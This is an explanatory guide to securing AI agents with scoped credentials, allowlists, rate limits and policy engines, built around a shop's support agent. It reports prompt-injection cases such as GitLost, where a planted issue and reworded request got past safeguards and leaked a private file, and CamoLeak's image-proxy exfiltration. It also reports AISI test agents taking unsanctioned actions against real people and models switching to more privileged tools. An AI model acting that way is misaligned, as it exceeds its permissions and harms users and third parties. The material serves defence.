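Anyone who copies a credential can use it until it expires or someone revokes it. The shop could issue a new credential for each ticket and set it to expire after ten minutes. Many online services use OAuth, a standard that lets a user give one program limited access to another. The program receives an access token, which usually expires fairly soon, and often a refresh token, which it can exchange for new access tokens.

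In August 2025, thieves stole both kinds of token from Salesloft, the company behind an AI sales chat agent called Drift. Businesses had connected Drift to Salesforce, where they keep customer records. The Hacker News (2025) reported that Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, some of which may have lost nothing.

*Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's findings that thieves exported large amounts of data between 8 and 18 August, then searched it for passwords and keys to other systems. Salesloft and Salesforce revoked the tokens on 20 August. The thieves didn't need to manipulate the chat agent, so a model that resisted every prompt injection would not have prevented the theft.

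Larsen and colleagues recommend session timeouts, which limit how long a stolen session remains useful. But because the thieves also had refresh tokens, making access tokens expire sooner would probably have achieved little unless the refresh tokens expired too. Restricting where the tokens worked might have done more. Google's list of the addresses involved includes many exit points of Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. If Salesforce had accepted Drift's tokens only from Drift's own servers, it would have rejected those requests, but not requests from thieves working inside Drift's servers.

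Narrower access to data would have reduced the harm however the thieves connected. They queried customer accounts, sales opportunities, user details and support cases, and one query requested up to 10,000 cases. If a business's Drift connection had no access to support cases, the thieves couldn't have used it to read those cases or any passwords customers had written in them.

The thieves also used Drift tokens to read email in very few Google Workspace accounts. According to Larsen and colleagues, the thieves could reach only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not others in the same organisation. This suggests that narrow access would have contained the Salesforce theft too.

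### Proxies that hold the key

An agent can't leak a key it doesn't have, even if a malicious web page tells it to. A proxy, a separate program that passes requests on, can hold the key and attach it to each call. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes this arrangement in GitHub Agentic Workflows, which uses agents to automate work on software projects. The agent runs in an isolated container with no keys in it. One proxy adds the key for the language model, and a separate gateway holds the credentials for tools.

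However, the agent can still use the keys. If a proxy attaches its key to every request, it becomes a confused deputy, like the Tymshare compiler. The proxy therefore needs to check which resource each request concerns and who the agent is acting for.

In July 2026, the security firm Noma published an attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows that didn't involve stealing a key. Levi's *GitLost* describes a workflow that started whenever someone assigned an issue (a question or bug report on a project's page). The agent read the issue and replied with a public comment. It could also read the organisation's other code repositories, including private ones.

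Levi posted an issue that looked like a request from a vice-president of sales after a customer meeting. After an automated process assigned the issue, the agent fetched one file from a public repository and another from a private one, then posted the contents of both in a public comment. Levi got past GitHub's safeguards against this by rewording the request and adding the word "Additionally". An attacker would have needed only the ability to open an issue. The demonstration shows that the attack was possible, but it used Noma's own repositories and is not evidence that anyone was harmed.

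Restricting the agent to the public repository would have prevented the leak. According to GitHub's FAQ, a workflow can read other repositories only if its owner configures an access token that covers them. The `allowed-repos` setting can narrow this access further, but the sample configuration in GitHub's *Example* permits `myorg/*`, meaning every repository in the organisation. That value would have allowed Levi's attack, because both repositories belonged to the same organisation.

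If a workflow needs private files, an employee could approve its comments before they become public. Making the agent read-only would not have been enough, because it only had to read the private file, and posting comments was part of its job.

InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) reports that the service now gives agents read-only access by default and runs write operations in jobs with separate permissions. Those protections don't cover custom jobs or workflows with direct write permission, so security still depends largely on how each owner configures their workflows.

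### Where an agent can send things

A firewall with a network allowlist blocks every outgoing connection except those to listed addresses. For example, a configuration in GitHub Next's *Security Best Practices* permits only `api.example.com`. If the shop's agent followed instructions in a ticket to upload the customer table to an unlisted website, the firewall would block the connection.

The firewall can't block some recipients and allow others at the same address, though. An agent can reach millions of people through one email service, so the email tool needs its own list of approved recipients. The shop can be stricter and allow replies only to the customer who opened the ticket and refunds only to the card that paid for the order.

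Developers should also separate test systems from production systems, which serve real customers. While the shop tests its agent, it should use invented orders, a key that the real payment system rejects, and a mail system that delivers everything to a test inbox. Otherwise a mistake during testing could send money to real people.

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, ran simulated hacking exercises 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and switched off the model developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the runs used this access to take 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project, but the project's maintainer refused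 it. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The activity lasted from 25 July until 28 July, when general security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. AISI stopped the runs within an hour of the alert. AISI had left the internet connection open, so the agents reached the internet without breaking out of their sandbox. Nobody had planted instructions for them to follow, so destination limits can be useful even without an attacker.

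An allowlist would have blocked the agents' connections through Tor. But some of the activity took place on GitHub, where programmers often download tools. If GitHub were on the list, the firewall would also need to distinguish downloading a file from posting a message. Copying the necessary tools into the test environment in advance would avoid this problem.

AISI now requires its staff to justify internet access and is adding finer network controls. It cautions that these events were few and happened under unusual conditions, so it can't estimate how likely they are elsewhere. In some runs, faulty instructions had also made the exercise appear unsolvable by permitted means.

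Data can leave through an allowed destination even when posting is blocked. In the CamoLeak attack, it left through GitHub's image proxy, which fetches pictures for people viewing a page. An attacker who controls which pictures an agent requests can encode a stolen password in the sequence of requests, all of which go to an address the firewall allows.

The shop has a similar problem with its ticket replies. An attacker who opens a ticket is an approved recipient, so destination limits will not stop the agent from sending that person someone else's address. The shop can prevent this by not giving the agent access to that address.

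### Private data, untrusted content and outside communication

GitLost combined the three conditions that *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. Together, they let an attacker put instructions in the untrusted content that make the agent read private data and send it out. This kind of theft fails if any one of the conditions is missing.

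The combination is common in software development. *GitInject* (2026) describes agents in automated build and test systems. These agents read proposed changes from strangers, hold a token for the repository, and can post comments that every contributor sees.

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns the warning into a design rule. According to Conffab's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), an agent should have no more than two of the three properties in a session until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection. Meta's version of the last property is broader than Willison's because it covers changing things as well as communicating, so an agent that can delete files but can't send them anywhere would have it.

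Meta illustrates the problem with an email assistant that summarises new messages, searches the inbox for context and sends replies. It seems to need all three properties, but the developer could remove any one of them:

| Property removed | How the assistant would work | What its owner would lose | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | It reads mail only from approved senders | Help with messages from anyone new | An approved sender forwards a malicious message |
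| Private data | It sees one new message at a time and can reply only to the sender | Replies that draw on earlier messages | A malicious message makes it send an embarrassing reply |
| Outside communication | It writes drafts, and the owner sends them | Automatic replies | The owner sends a bad draft without reading it properly |

The developer might instead try to split the work between two sessions, one that reads new messages from strangers and one that searches the inbox and sends replies. This only works if the attacker's text can't pass from the first session to the second. A proposed meeting time could safely pass as a date and an hour, but a free-text summary could carry the attacker's instructions. The inbox also contains old messages from strangers, so the second session would read untrusted content anyway.

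Letting the assistant write drafts but not send them is probably the best choice for most people, because it can still read everything it needs. The assistant needs all three properties only if it has to send mail unattended. For agents that need all three, Meta recommends supervision such as human approval, according to Blockchain.News' *Meta Introduces Agents Rule of Two for Enhanced AI Security*. The email program should also not load remote images when displaying a draft or summary, because an attacker could use them to extract data before the owner presses "send".

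Conffab reproduces a diagram that labels every pair of properties "safe". That is too strong, because an assistant that can't send anything could still write a summary that persuades its owner to pay a false invoice. The rule is more useful for finding the agents that most need other limits.

### Narrowing the shop's key and internet access

The support agent has all three properties, since it reads tickets from strangers, looks up customer data, and sends replies and refunds. The shop could have an employee approve everything, but then the agent would save little work. The developer can instead make sure that the only private data in a session belongs to the customer who will receive the reply:

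1. The developer creates a database account for the agent alone. It can read a few columns of the orders and refunds tables and add lines to the refunds table. It can't read the customer table, and it can't change or delete anything.
2. When a ticket arrives, the ticket system issues a credential that names both the agent and the customer and expires after ten minutes. The database returns only that customer's rows.
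3. A proxy holds the credential and attaches it only to calls from `look_up_order` and `refund_order`. Neither the model nor its container ever has it.
4. A firewall blocks every outgoing connection except those to the proxy, the ticket system and the company that provides the model.
5. The ticket system sends the reply to the customer who opened the ticket, after removing any links and pictures.
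6. The developer gives the shop's other programs their own accounts and cancels the old administrator key, in case a copy remains in a log or a configuration file.

If the kettle ticket contains a hidden instruction to send the last fifty orders to another address, the database returns only one customer's orders, and the firewall blocks the connection. A bug in `look_up_order` can't expose other customers' orders either, because the database checks the customer's identity independently.

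The new limits create some work for employees. If a man writes about a present his wife ordered, an employee will have to help him because the order belongs to her account. The agent also can't track parcels on a courier's website. If customers often ask about deliveries, the developer could add the courier's address to the allowlist and write a function that sends the courier only a tracking number.

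Anyone who takes over a customer's account can still read whatever the agent is allowed to tell that customer. Someone with two hundred accounts, each with a genuine order, can still make a false refund claim from each one.

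## How often and how much an agent can act

The shop's agent can now refund at most £50 on an order, and only on orders that belong to the customer who opened the ticket. But it can still issue thousands of these refunds. Suppose a fault in the ticket system reopens thousands of old complaints one Saturday evening. Employees had settled them by sending replacements, so the refunds table shows no earlier refunds. The agent treats every complaint as a new claim and pays £50 on each. No single refund exceeds the agent's permissions, so the database accepts them all.

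### What each limit bounds

A rate limit caps the number of calls in a period, such as refunds per minute. A quota caps a total, such as refunds per day. A concurrency cap restricts how many tickets the agent works on at the same time. A step limit ends a task after a fixed number of tool calls, and a value cap restricts the size of one action. The shop might use all five:

| Limit | Setting in the shop | What it bounds | What it still allows |
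|---|---|---|---|
| Value cap | £50 per order | The loss from one bad refund | Any number of £50 refunds |
| Rate limit | Two refunds a minute, after a burst of up to five | The loss before someone reacts | A loss that grows until someone reacts |
| Quota | 40 refunds a day | The loss in one day | The same loss again the next day |
| Concurrency cap | Ten tickets at a time | The load on other systems, and the number of unfinished actions when someone stops the agent | Fast actions one after another |
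| Step limit | 20 tool calls per ticket | A loop within one ticket | The same loop in every other ticket |

Each operation needs its own limits. The agent looks up far more orders than it refunds, so a single limit loose enough for lookups would allow too many refunds.

A concurrency cap also slows the agent down, but not reliably. If every ticket takes at least 30 seconds, an agent capped at ten tickets at a time can finish at most 20 a minute. A faster model would raise that figure without anyone changing a setting.

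### The token bucket

A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, an algorithm from telecommunications networks. The tokens are only a count, unrelated to the access tokens that programs use to log in. The bucket has a capacity *b* and a refill rate *r*. For the shop's refunds, *b* is 5 and *r* is 2 a minute:

1. The bucket starts full, with five tokens.
2. The software adds two tokens a minute. When the bucket is full, it discards any extra.
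3. When the agent requests a refund, the software checks whether the bucket contains a token.
4. If it does, the software removes one token and lets the refund go ahead.
5. If the bucket is empty, the software refuses the refund or holds it until a token arrives.

If seven requests arrive together at 9:00, only five go through. The bucket gains one token half a minute later and, if no more requests arrive, is full again at 9:02:30.

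At the start of any period the bucket holds at most *b* tokens, and during a period of length *t* it gains at most *r·t* more. Every call uses up a token, so the number of calls that pass can't exceed:

b + r·t

For the shop, that is seven refunds in any one minute and 125 in any one hour. A simpler counter that allows 120 refunds an hour and resets on the hour has a similar average rate, but it would let the agent make 120 refunds at 9:59 and another 120 at 10:00. The token bucket would allow at most nine in those two minutes.

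The choice between refusing and holding in step 5 matters more for an agent than for network traffic. If the software holds the excess refunds in a queue, they will go out later at two a minute unless someone cancels them. If it refuses them, the model receives an error and may try again.

The shop can choose *b* and *r* from its own records. If customers have never needed more than four genuine refunds in a minute, a bucket of five will rarely delay anyone. The daily quota is harder to set because a bad batch of kettles could bring in 60 genuine claims in a day, and a quota of 40 would leave 20 of them for employees to handle.

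### Calculating exposure

Let *D* be the response time, from the first harmful call until someone stops the agent, and let *h* be the most harm one call can do. The most harm the agent can do before it stops is then:

exposure ≤ (b + r·D)·h

Suppose the agent has no rate limit and works through the reopened complaints at 200 refunds a minute. An employee notices and stops it after 30 minutes, when it has paid out 200 × 30 × £50 = £300,000. With the token bucket, it could have paid out at most (5 + 2 × 30) × £50 = £3,250. The quota of 40 refunds a day lowers this maximum to £2,000.

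These figures depend on an employee responding within half an hour. If the fault starts at nine on Saturday evening and nobody looks until nine on Monday morning, *D* is 36 hours:

| Limits on refunds of £50 | Exposure after 30 minutes | Exposure after 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on number, 200 a minute | £300,000 | £21.6 million |
| Token bucket | £3,250 | £216,250 |
| Token bucket and daily quota | £2,000 | £6,000 |

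The shop would run out of orders to refund long before it lost £21.6 million. The other figures are also upper limits, since some of the refunds would be genuine. But the token bucket alone gives little protection over a weekend, while the quota limits losses even if nobody is watching. The quota's £6,000 covers three daily allowances because the fault falls on Saturday, Sunday and Monday.

The time a quota resets can also matter. If a 30-minute incident runs past midnight, the agent can use allowance from both days and make all 65 refunds the bucket permits, which brings the exposure back to £3,250. Counting refunds over the previous 24 hours instead of per calendar day prevents this.

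The response time includes the time taken to notice the problem, which is often the longest part. AISI stopped its hacking exercises within an hour of the alert, but its agents had already been active for about three days. Estimating *D* from how quickly staff acted on the alert would have given a figure about seventy times too low.

The formula also lets you compare limits with faster monitoring. With no limit on the number of refunds, an employee would have to stop the agent within about 20 seconds to keep the loss to £3,250. Once the bucket is in place, cutting the response time from 30 minutes to 15 saves at most another £1,500.

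### Where the formula gives false comfort

A token bucket always lets the first call through. If that call deletes the orders table and there is no backup, *h* is the value of the whole table, and no choice of *b* or *r* will help. The developer has to remove the operation or require approval for it. Disclosures are similar because nobody can take back a password once a stranger has read it. Levi's attack on GitHub Agentic Workflows needed only one public comment.

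A business has more time to catch an agent's mistakes when the actions are reversible. IMDA describes how Dayos, a company that automates office work, lets an agent handle password resets and similar requests with no engineer involved. A reviewer audits a sample of these actions biweekly, which would be far too slow for refunds. Dayos assigns only fully reversible actions to this category, so it can correct mistakes without lasting damage.

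Slow harm can stay below every limit. Three false refunds a day would fit within a bucket that refills at two a minute and a quota of 40 a day, but would cost the shop £54,750 over a year. The formula still holds, but *D* is now a year, so the ceiling it gives is too high to be useful. Lowering the limits enough to stop three false refunds a day would also stop most honest ones. The shop would do better to compare a sample of refunds with returned goods every month. AISI's agents took only 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs, so a cap on the number of calls would probably have made little difference in those runs either.

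Limits also multiply if several agents each have their own. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the other "Five Eyes" countries (the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom), warns that agents may create sub-agents in ways their operators can't always see. If *n* sub-agents each have a separate bucket, the exposure becomes:

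exposure ≤ n·(b + r·D)·h

Ten sub-agents with the shop's settings could pay out £32,500 in half an hour. A separate bucket for each ticket would be even worse, because every reopened complaint would start with five tokens and need only one. The limit would never block anything, and the shop would again lose £300,000.

Counting by customer account has the same weakness when one person controls many accounts. An attacker with two hundred accounts could collect £10,000 by making one false claim from each, without exceeding the limit on any account. A limit for the whole shop is therefore essential, but the attacker could use up all 40 refunds early in the day, and every honest customer after that would have to wait for an employee. Also limiting each customer account to, say, two refunds a day would make this harder, but the attacker would still need only twenty accounts.

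One call can contain many actions. If the developer added a function that refunded a list of orders, refunding 500 orders would use only one token. An email to a mailing list can reach thousands of recipients in one call, and one query in the Drift theft requested up to 10,000 support cases. The limit should therefore count refunds, recipients or records rather than calls.

A limit on refunds can count money directly. A bucket that holds £250 and refills at £100 a minute limits exposure to £3,250 after 30 minutes, however the agent divides or combines its refunds. Small refunds use less of the allowance than large ones, so more of the honest customers get their money without waiting.

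IMDA's framework describes a limit on money at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a credential that caps the total bank transfer at base salaries plus a margin. Separate hardware then checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. Because one transfer pays everybody, a limit on the number of transfers would achieve little. The cap doesn't ensure that each employee receives the right share. IMDA gives no figures on how often the hardware has blocked a payment.

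The effects of one action can also multiply in later steps. IMDA gives the example of a supply chain in which an agent invents a stock figure and later steps reorder far too much or too little. Because the agent made only one mistake, a limit on its own calls would not prevent the bad orders, so the purchasing system needs its own limit.

### Where to keep the count

Most of these problems arise because the counter is in the wrong place. The nearer it is to the resource that the agent can damage, the less it misses:

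| Place | What the count can miss |
|---|---|
| The model's instructions | Anything, because the model may miscount or ignore the limit |
| The software that runs one agent | Other sessions, sub-agents, and calls before a restart |
| A tool or proxy that every session shares | Calls that reach the payment system another way |
| The payment system | Harm that involves no payment |

If an agent uses a shell to run a script that sends a thousand requests, the agent's software counts one command, while a proxy that handles the requests counts a thousand.

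The payment system is the best place to enforce the shop's refund limit because every refund passes through it, whichever ticket or sub-agent started it. The system must be able to identify the agent's refunds, or it would also block the employees who take over when the agent reaches its quota. The agent's own database account makes this possible if the refunds table records which account added each row.

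Even a well-placed counter can fail in two ways. If two requests arrive at the same instant, both may go through on the last token, so the software should check for a token and remove it in a single step that no other request can interrupt. The software may also be unable to reach the counter. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends that agents stop by default and pass uncertain cases to a person, so the safer rule is to refuse the refund until the counter works again.

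### Loops, retries and cost

An agent that can't reach its goal may keep trying. IMDA lists getting stuck in loops after errors among the common failures that users should learn to recognise, and warns that a malfunctioning agent can overwhelm other systems with requests. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a hypothetical case in which a small flaw makes several agents repeatedly replan and pass vague subtasks to each other. Tool calls increase until the system runs short of resources. Some steps then fail, and the agents fill the gaps with invented results that other agents accept as true. The scenario is useful for planning, but it doesn't show how often such loops occur.

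A step limit is the simplest remedy. IMDA describes an agent that Cyber Sierra, a Singapore company, built to answer security questionnaires. Each draft must pass two checks, one by a language model and one based on numerical scores. The agent revises drafts that fail, but the software ends the run if no draft passes both checks within three attempts. A limit like this suits tasks with a clear test of success. In customer support, a genuine but complicated complaint may take many lookups, so an agent that reaches the limit should hand the ticket to an employee with a note of what it has done.

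Retries can multiply even when the agent behaves sensibly. Suppose the payment system slows down and calls start to time out. The agent makes three attempts, the refund function makes three attempts each time the agent calls it, and the proxy makes three attempts for each of those. One refund becomes 27 requests to an already slow system. When many agents do this at once, they create a retry storm, which can keep the payment system from recovering.

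The developer can prevent most of this by letting only one layer retry and making it wait longer after each failure. A circuit breaker also helps. This software stops all calls to a failing service for a while, then lets one through as a test. If the test succeeds, calls resume as normal.

A retry can also repeat an action that already worked. If the payment system pays a £10 partial refund on a £40 kettle but its confirmation gets lost, the agent may request the same refund again. `refund_order` would accept it because the total is still below the kettle's price, so the customer could receive £10 four times. To prevent this, the software should give each refund a unique number and reuse it for retries, and the payment system should ignore any number it has already processed.

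Long loops are expensive even if they do no other damage. The model usually rereads the earlier steps every time it takes a new one. If each step adds 1,000 words, a task with *n* steps makes the model read this many words in total:

1,000 · n(n + 1)/2

That comes to 210,000 words for 20 steps and 20.1 million for 200. The longer task has ten times as many steps but costs nearly a hundred times as much to process, unless the provider charges less for repeated text. A limit on the number of requests is therefore only a rough limit on spending.

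The Australian Signals Directorate warns that attackers can use "sponge attacks" to deliberately use up computing power, memory or API calls. OWASP (2026) covers this problem under *Unbounded Consumption* in its list of LLM risks. According to the security company Invicti, OWASP now considers counting requests insufficient and recommends cost controls that account for how much text the model processes, along with spending caps and circuit breakers for agents.

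Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth in that edition. According to Citadelo, another security company, the ranking draws on 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases, but these carry only 25% of the weight, less than a community vote. The databases probably omit many accidental loops, since a company that has only run up a large bill has little reason to report a vulnerability.

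### Evidence from experiments

The maximum exposure can be calculated, but how an agent behaves when it reaches a limit has to be tested. A model may respond to a refusal as it would to a temporary fault, and Yang and colleagues found that temporary faults made several models switch to tools with more privileges. If the shop had kept its SQL tool, an agent that had reached its refund limit might have used it to write directly to the refunds table. The refusal message should tell the agent to pass the ticket to an employee, but it is safer if the agent has no other way to issue the refund.

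Neither the Australian Signals Directorate's guidance nor OWASP's 2025 entry on excessive agency cites any test of rate limits on agents. The experiments on causal gating and AgentSandbox wouldn't show much benefit from rate limits, because they measured the share of attacks that succeeded, and an attack can succeed with a single harmful call. A limit that reduced 6,000 bad refunds to 65 would not change that score. A more informative test would run an agent on a mix of legitimate and malicious tickets for several simulated days, then measure the total loss, the number of honest customers who had to wait, and what the agent did after each refusal.

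### Restriction or monitoring

Official guidance classifies rate limits in different ways. OWASP groups them with logging and monitoring. In its mailbox example, a rate limit on sending would reduce the theft but not prevent it. IMDA counts them as runtime controls, which monitor an agent and intervene while it works, as opposed to safeguards that developers configure in advance.

The Australian Signals Directorate lists rate limiting, along with sandboxing and encryption, in an appendix on what organisations need before they introduce agents. The main text also includes rate limiting under performance monitoring, as a way to interrupt long-running tasks and disrupt malicious workflows.

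A rate limit is better understood as a restriction, because once it is reached, it blocks honest and false claims alike. But a count of calls can also support monitoring. IMDA suggests an alert when an agent makes too many repeated tool calls within a set time. The shop could alert an employee at 25 refunds in a day, before the quota of 40, to leave time to check whether the rush was genuine before any customer had to wait.

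Monitoring can also change the limit. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. If the shop's software detected refunds on orders that were several years old, it could cut the refill rate from two a minute to one every ten minutes until an employee reviewed them. A false alarm would delay some refunds but wouldn't stop them altogether.

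The shop can introduce value caps and quotas first, because they limit each day's loss even without monitoring. A rate limit without a quota depends much more on someone responding, as the weekend loss of £216,250 shows. If the developer can add only one piece of monitoring at first, it should be an alert sent whenever the payment system refuses a refund, and it should go to an employee who can switch the agent off.

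## How permission policies are written and enforced

The shop's limits are now spread across the refund function, the database account, the payment system and the firewall. A policy engine can check every tool call against one set of rules before the call runs. A manager can then read and change the rules without reading each tool's code.

### One refund through the policy engine

The engine usually sits in a gateway that every tool call has to pass through. Suppose the model has read the kettle ticket and requests a £40 refund:

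1. The gateway holds the call and sends the engine a description of it. The *identity* is the support agent, acting for the customer who opened the ticket. The *tool* is `refund_order`, and its *arguments* are the order number and £40. The *context* is anything else the rules need, such as who placed the order, what it cost and how much the shop has already refunded.
2. The engine compares this description with the rules.
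3. If the rules allow the call, the gateway passes it to the refund function. If they forbid it, the model receives an error. If they require approval, the gateway holds the call until an employee responds.
4. The engine records the call, the decision and the rule behind it.

The shop's policy could be as short as this:

```
FORBID look_up_order, refund_order
    if order.customer is not ticket.customer

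FORBID refund_order
    if order.refunded + amount > order.price

ASK AN EMPLOYEE before refund_order
    if order.refunded + amount > £50

ALLOW look_up_order, refund_order, reply_to_customer
    if agent is "support"

REFUSE everything else
```

The engine checks the rules in order and applies the first one that matches. The kettle refund reaches the ALLOW rule and goes through. A £180 refund for the coffee machine waits for an employee, who only has to confirm it. The first rule blocks a refund on someone else's order, and a call to `delete_order` reaches the last line.

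As with the shop's functions, `ticket.customer` has to come from the ticket system, not from the model. The engine gets `order.price` from the database for the same reason.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells a gateway of this kind, with rules written in a policy language called Cedar. According to AWS's *AGENTSEC02-BP01 Implement tool authorization*, the gateway blocks calls by default, and a rule that forbids a call always overrides one that permits it. Rules can refer to the user's role, the tool's arguments or the time of day. For example, a rule might let clinicians reschedule appointments only for their own patients. A separate workflow handles approvals by pausing the agent until a person responds. AWS advises passing the request to someone else if nobody responds in time.

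*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited common agent frameworks and found that they restrict which tools an agent has but don't check each call by default, so developers can't assume that these checks are in place.

### Why a system prompt cannot replace the engine

The developer could put the same rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads before each ticket. But guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, warns that prompts can be "bypassed, ignored, or overridden" (reported in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*).

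The model reads the system prompt and the ticket together, so the wording of the ticket can change how it applies the rules. The engine only compares an amount with a limit, so it refuses £5,000 when the limit is £50, however the ticket is worded. Christodorescu and colleagues add that nobody can prove that a model will always enforce a policy, whereas engineers can formally verify ordinary software. Describing the limits in the prompt is still useful, because the model will then probably make fewer calls that the engine has to refuse.

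The engine can only check what the rules mention. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) points out that a policy may permit a call based on outdated evidence. If an employee posted a replacement kettle this morning and the database doesn't show it, the policy above will still allow the refund.

### Written by hand, from the task or from logs

People can write a policy by hand when the agent's job is stable, as the shop's is. But *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that writing policies manually is error-prone. The shop's policy, for example, doesn't refuse negative amounts. If the refund function accepted them and the payment software ignored them, the agent could alternate refunds of £40 and −£40. The recorded total would return to zero after each pair, and the customer would receive £40 each time. One more FORBID rule would prevent this, but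 the policy's author has to anticipate the problem to write it.

A single fixed policy is not enough for a general assistant, because the permissions it should have depend on the task. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) notes that sending email is legitimate when the task is to email Alice an update, but not when it is to summarise unread messages. If the policy allowed sending email during both tasks, a malicious message could cause the assistant to send the inbox to a stranger.

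Software can instead derive a policy from each task, which can be far more precise than a general limit. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) notes that a $500 spending cap doesn't entitle an agent to pay $499 when its user asked it to pay $100. However, a language model usually has to interpret the task. *Trust Is Not a Score* cites a study in which leading models left out permissions the work needed and granted others that were unused or sensitive, so telling the model to be stricter would not be enough.

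The last source for a permission policy is a record of what the agent has used. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) suggests that software should review the record of extra permissions and propose making a permission permanent if the agent needed it in a large enough share of recent tasks. The software would also propose removing permissions that the agent hadn't used for some time. The owner would decide each case, because a permission can be used often and still be unsafe to hold permanently. AWS similarly recommends removing unused permissions every quarter.

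Logs are a poor source for a first policy. If the shop had inferred one from the logs of its old SQL tool, the policy would have allowed any habitual reads of the whole customer table. If those logs covered six quiet months with no product recall, the policy would also block the unusual requests that a recall brings. *PRISM* (2026) instead runs tasks repeatedly in a sandbox with different tools available to find out which tools the tasks need. This method still depends on a representative set of tasks.

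Noyan's *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* proposes combining these sources, with a fixed maximum set of permissions for each role, a classifier that narrows the set to the current task, and a list of forbidden combinations. Because the classifier can only narrow the set, its mistakes can't give the agent more than its role allows.

### Log-only mode

A new policy may block legitimate requests that its writer forgot to allow. AWS therefore recommends first running the policy engine on live traffic in log-only mode, where it records whether it would have allowed each call but doesn't block any. The team reviews the records, corrects the rules and then switches to enforcement.

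Suppose the shop does this for two weeks and finds that the engine would have refused 30 refunds. In 25 of those cases, the customer had opened the ticket from an old account, but the order was on a new one. The developer could link those accounts before enforcing the rule so that the engine doesn't wrongly refuse those customers.

The other five might be fraudulent, and in log-only mode the shop would have paid them. The shop should therefore keep the database account, the £50 limit and the daily quota in force throughout the trial. It could also replay old tickets in its test system first, where a bad refund costs nothing.

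Live traffic may not contain any attacks, so two clean weeks are little evidence that the policy would stop one. The developer has to add malicious test tickets. Log-only mode also can't show what the agent does after a refusal, because no calls are refused. If an agent switches to a more powerful tool after an error, as in the tests by Yang and colleagues, the developer would see this only once enforcement began.

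### AgentDojo

Researchers have used AgentDojo, the benchmark from the AgentSandbox experiments, to test several of the systems that derive policies from tasks. Debenedetti and colleagues published it in 2024. It gives an agent simulated accounts and places the attacker's instructions in the data that the tools return.

The results depend heavily on the model. Shi and colleagues found that, without any defence, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time against an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, 6.8% against Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, and 4.8% against Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist injected instructions. The GPT-4o result therefore can't show how often a current model would follow these attacks, or how many a policy would prevent.

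A low rate doesn't show that a model is safe either. The attacks have been public since 2024, so developers may have trained models to resist them, and a determined attacker would write new ones.

Results depend on the set-up as much as on the model, so percentages from different studies cannot reasonably be compared. It is reasonable to compare an agent with and without a defence in the same study. In *Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026), nearly every attack succeeded against the undefended agent, which securely completed only 9 of 120 ordinary tasks. With the paper's defence, no attacks succeeded and the agent securely completed 88 tasks. Researchers also adjust the benchmark. Shi and colleagues left out two attacks that steer the agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, because they considered them unrealistic.

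### Progent

Progent uses a language model to write policies and ordinary software to enforce them:

1. Before the agent reads anything from outside, a language model reads the user's request and the list of tools, and writes the first policy.
2. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the policy. It applies rules that forbid a call before rules that allow it, and refuses any call that no rule covers.
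3. After each call, the language model decides whether the policy might need to change. It sees the call but not the result, so hidden instructions in the result can't affect this decision.
4. If a change might be necessary, the model reads the result and proposes a new policy.
5. A solver, which is software that can prove statements about logical rules, compares the two policies. The new policy takes effect automatically only if it allows nothing that the old one refused.

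If *A(P)* is the set of all calls that the current policy *P* allows, and *P′* is the proposed policy, the test in step 5 is:

A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

Lowering a refund limit from £50 to £40 passes this test, but raising it to £60 fails because the new policy would allow a £55 refund that the old one refused. Somebody therefore has to approve the increase.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The first policy allows the agent only to search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be sent over Slack, so the model proposes permission to read mail and post to Slack, which an approver accepts. Once the agent has looked up the right Slack account, the policy automatically narrows to that recipient. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker. If this misleads the model into proposing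 permission to send email, the solver identifies the proposal as an expansion and the approver can refuse it.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer:

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No Progent | 39.9% |
| First policy only, never updated | 2.5% |
| Updates, with every expansion approved automatically | 1.0% |
| Updates, with a person reviewing the first policy and every expansion | 0% |

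Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it could read any malicious text. Automatically approving policy updates was safer than keeping the policy fixed, because updates also narrow permissions. Refusing every expansion of permissions was even safer, but it blocks legitimate tasks like Alice's.

On ASB, another benchmark of prompt injection, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks used tools whose names and descriptions looked relevant to the user's task, and rules written by hand stopped all of them. Progent also helped models that already resisted most attacks, reducing the rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5% for Claude Sonnet 4. The paper reports that Progent maintained the share of ordinary tasks completed with GPT-4o on both benchmarks, but its text doesn't give the percentages.

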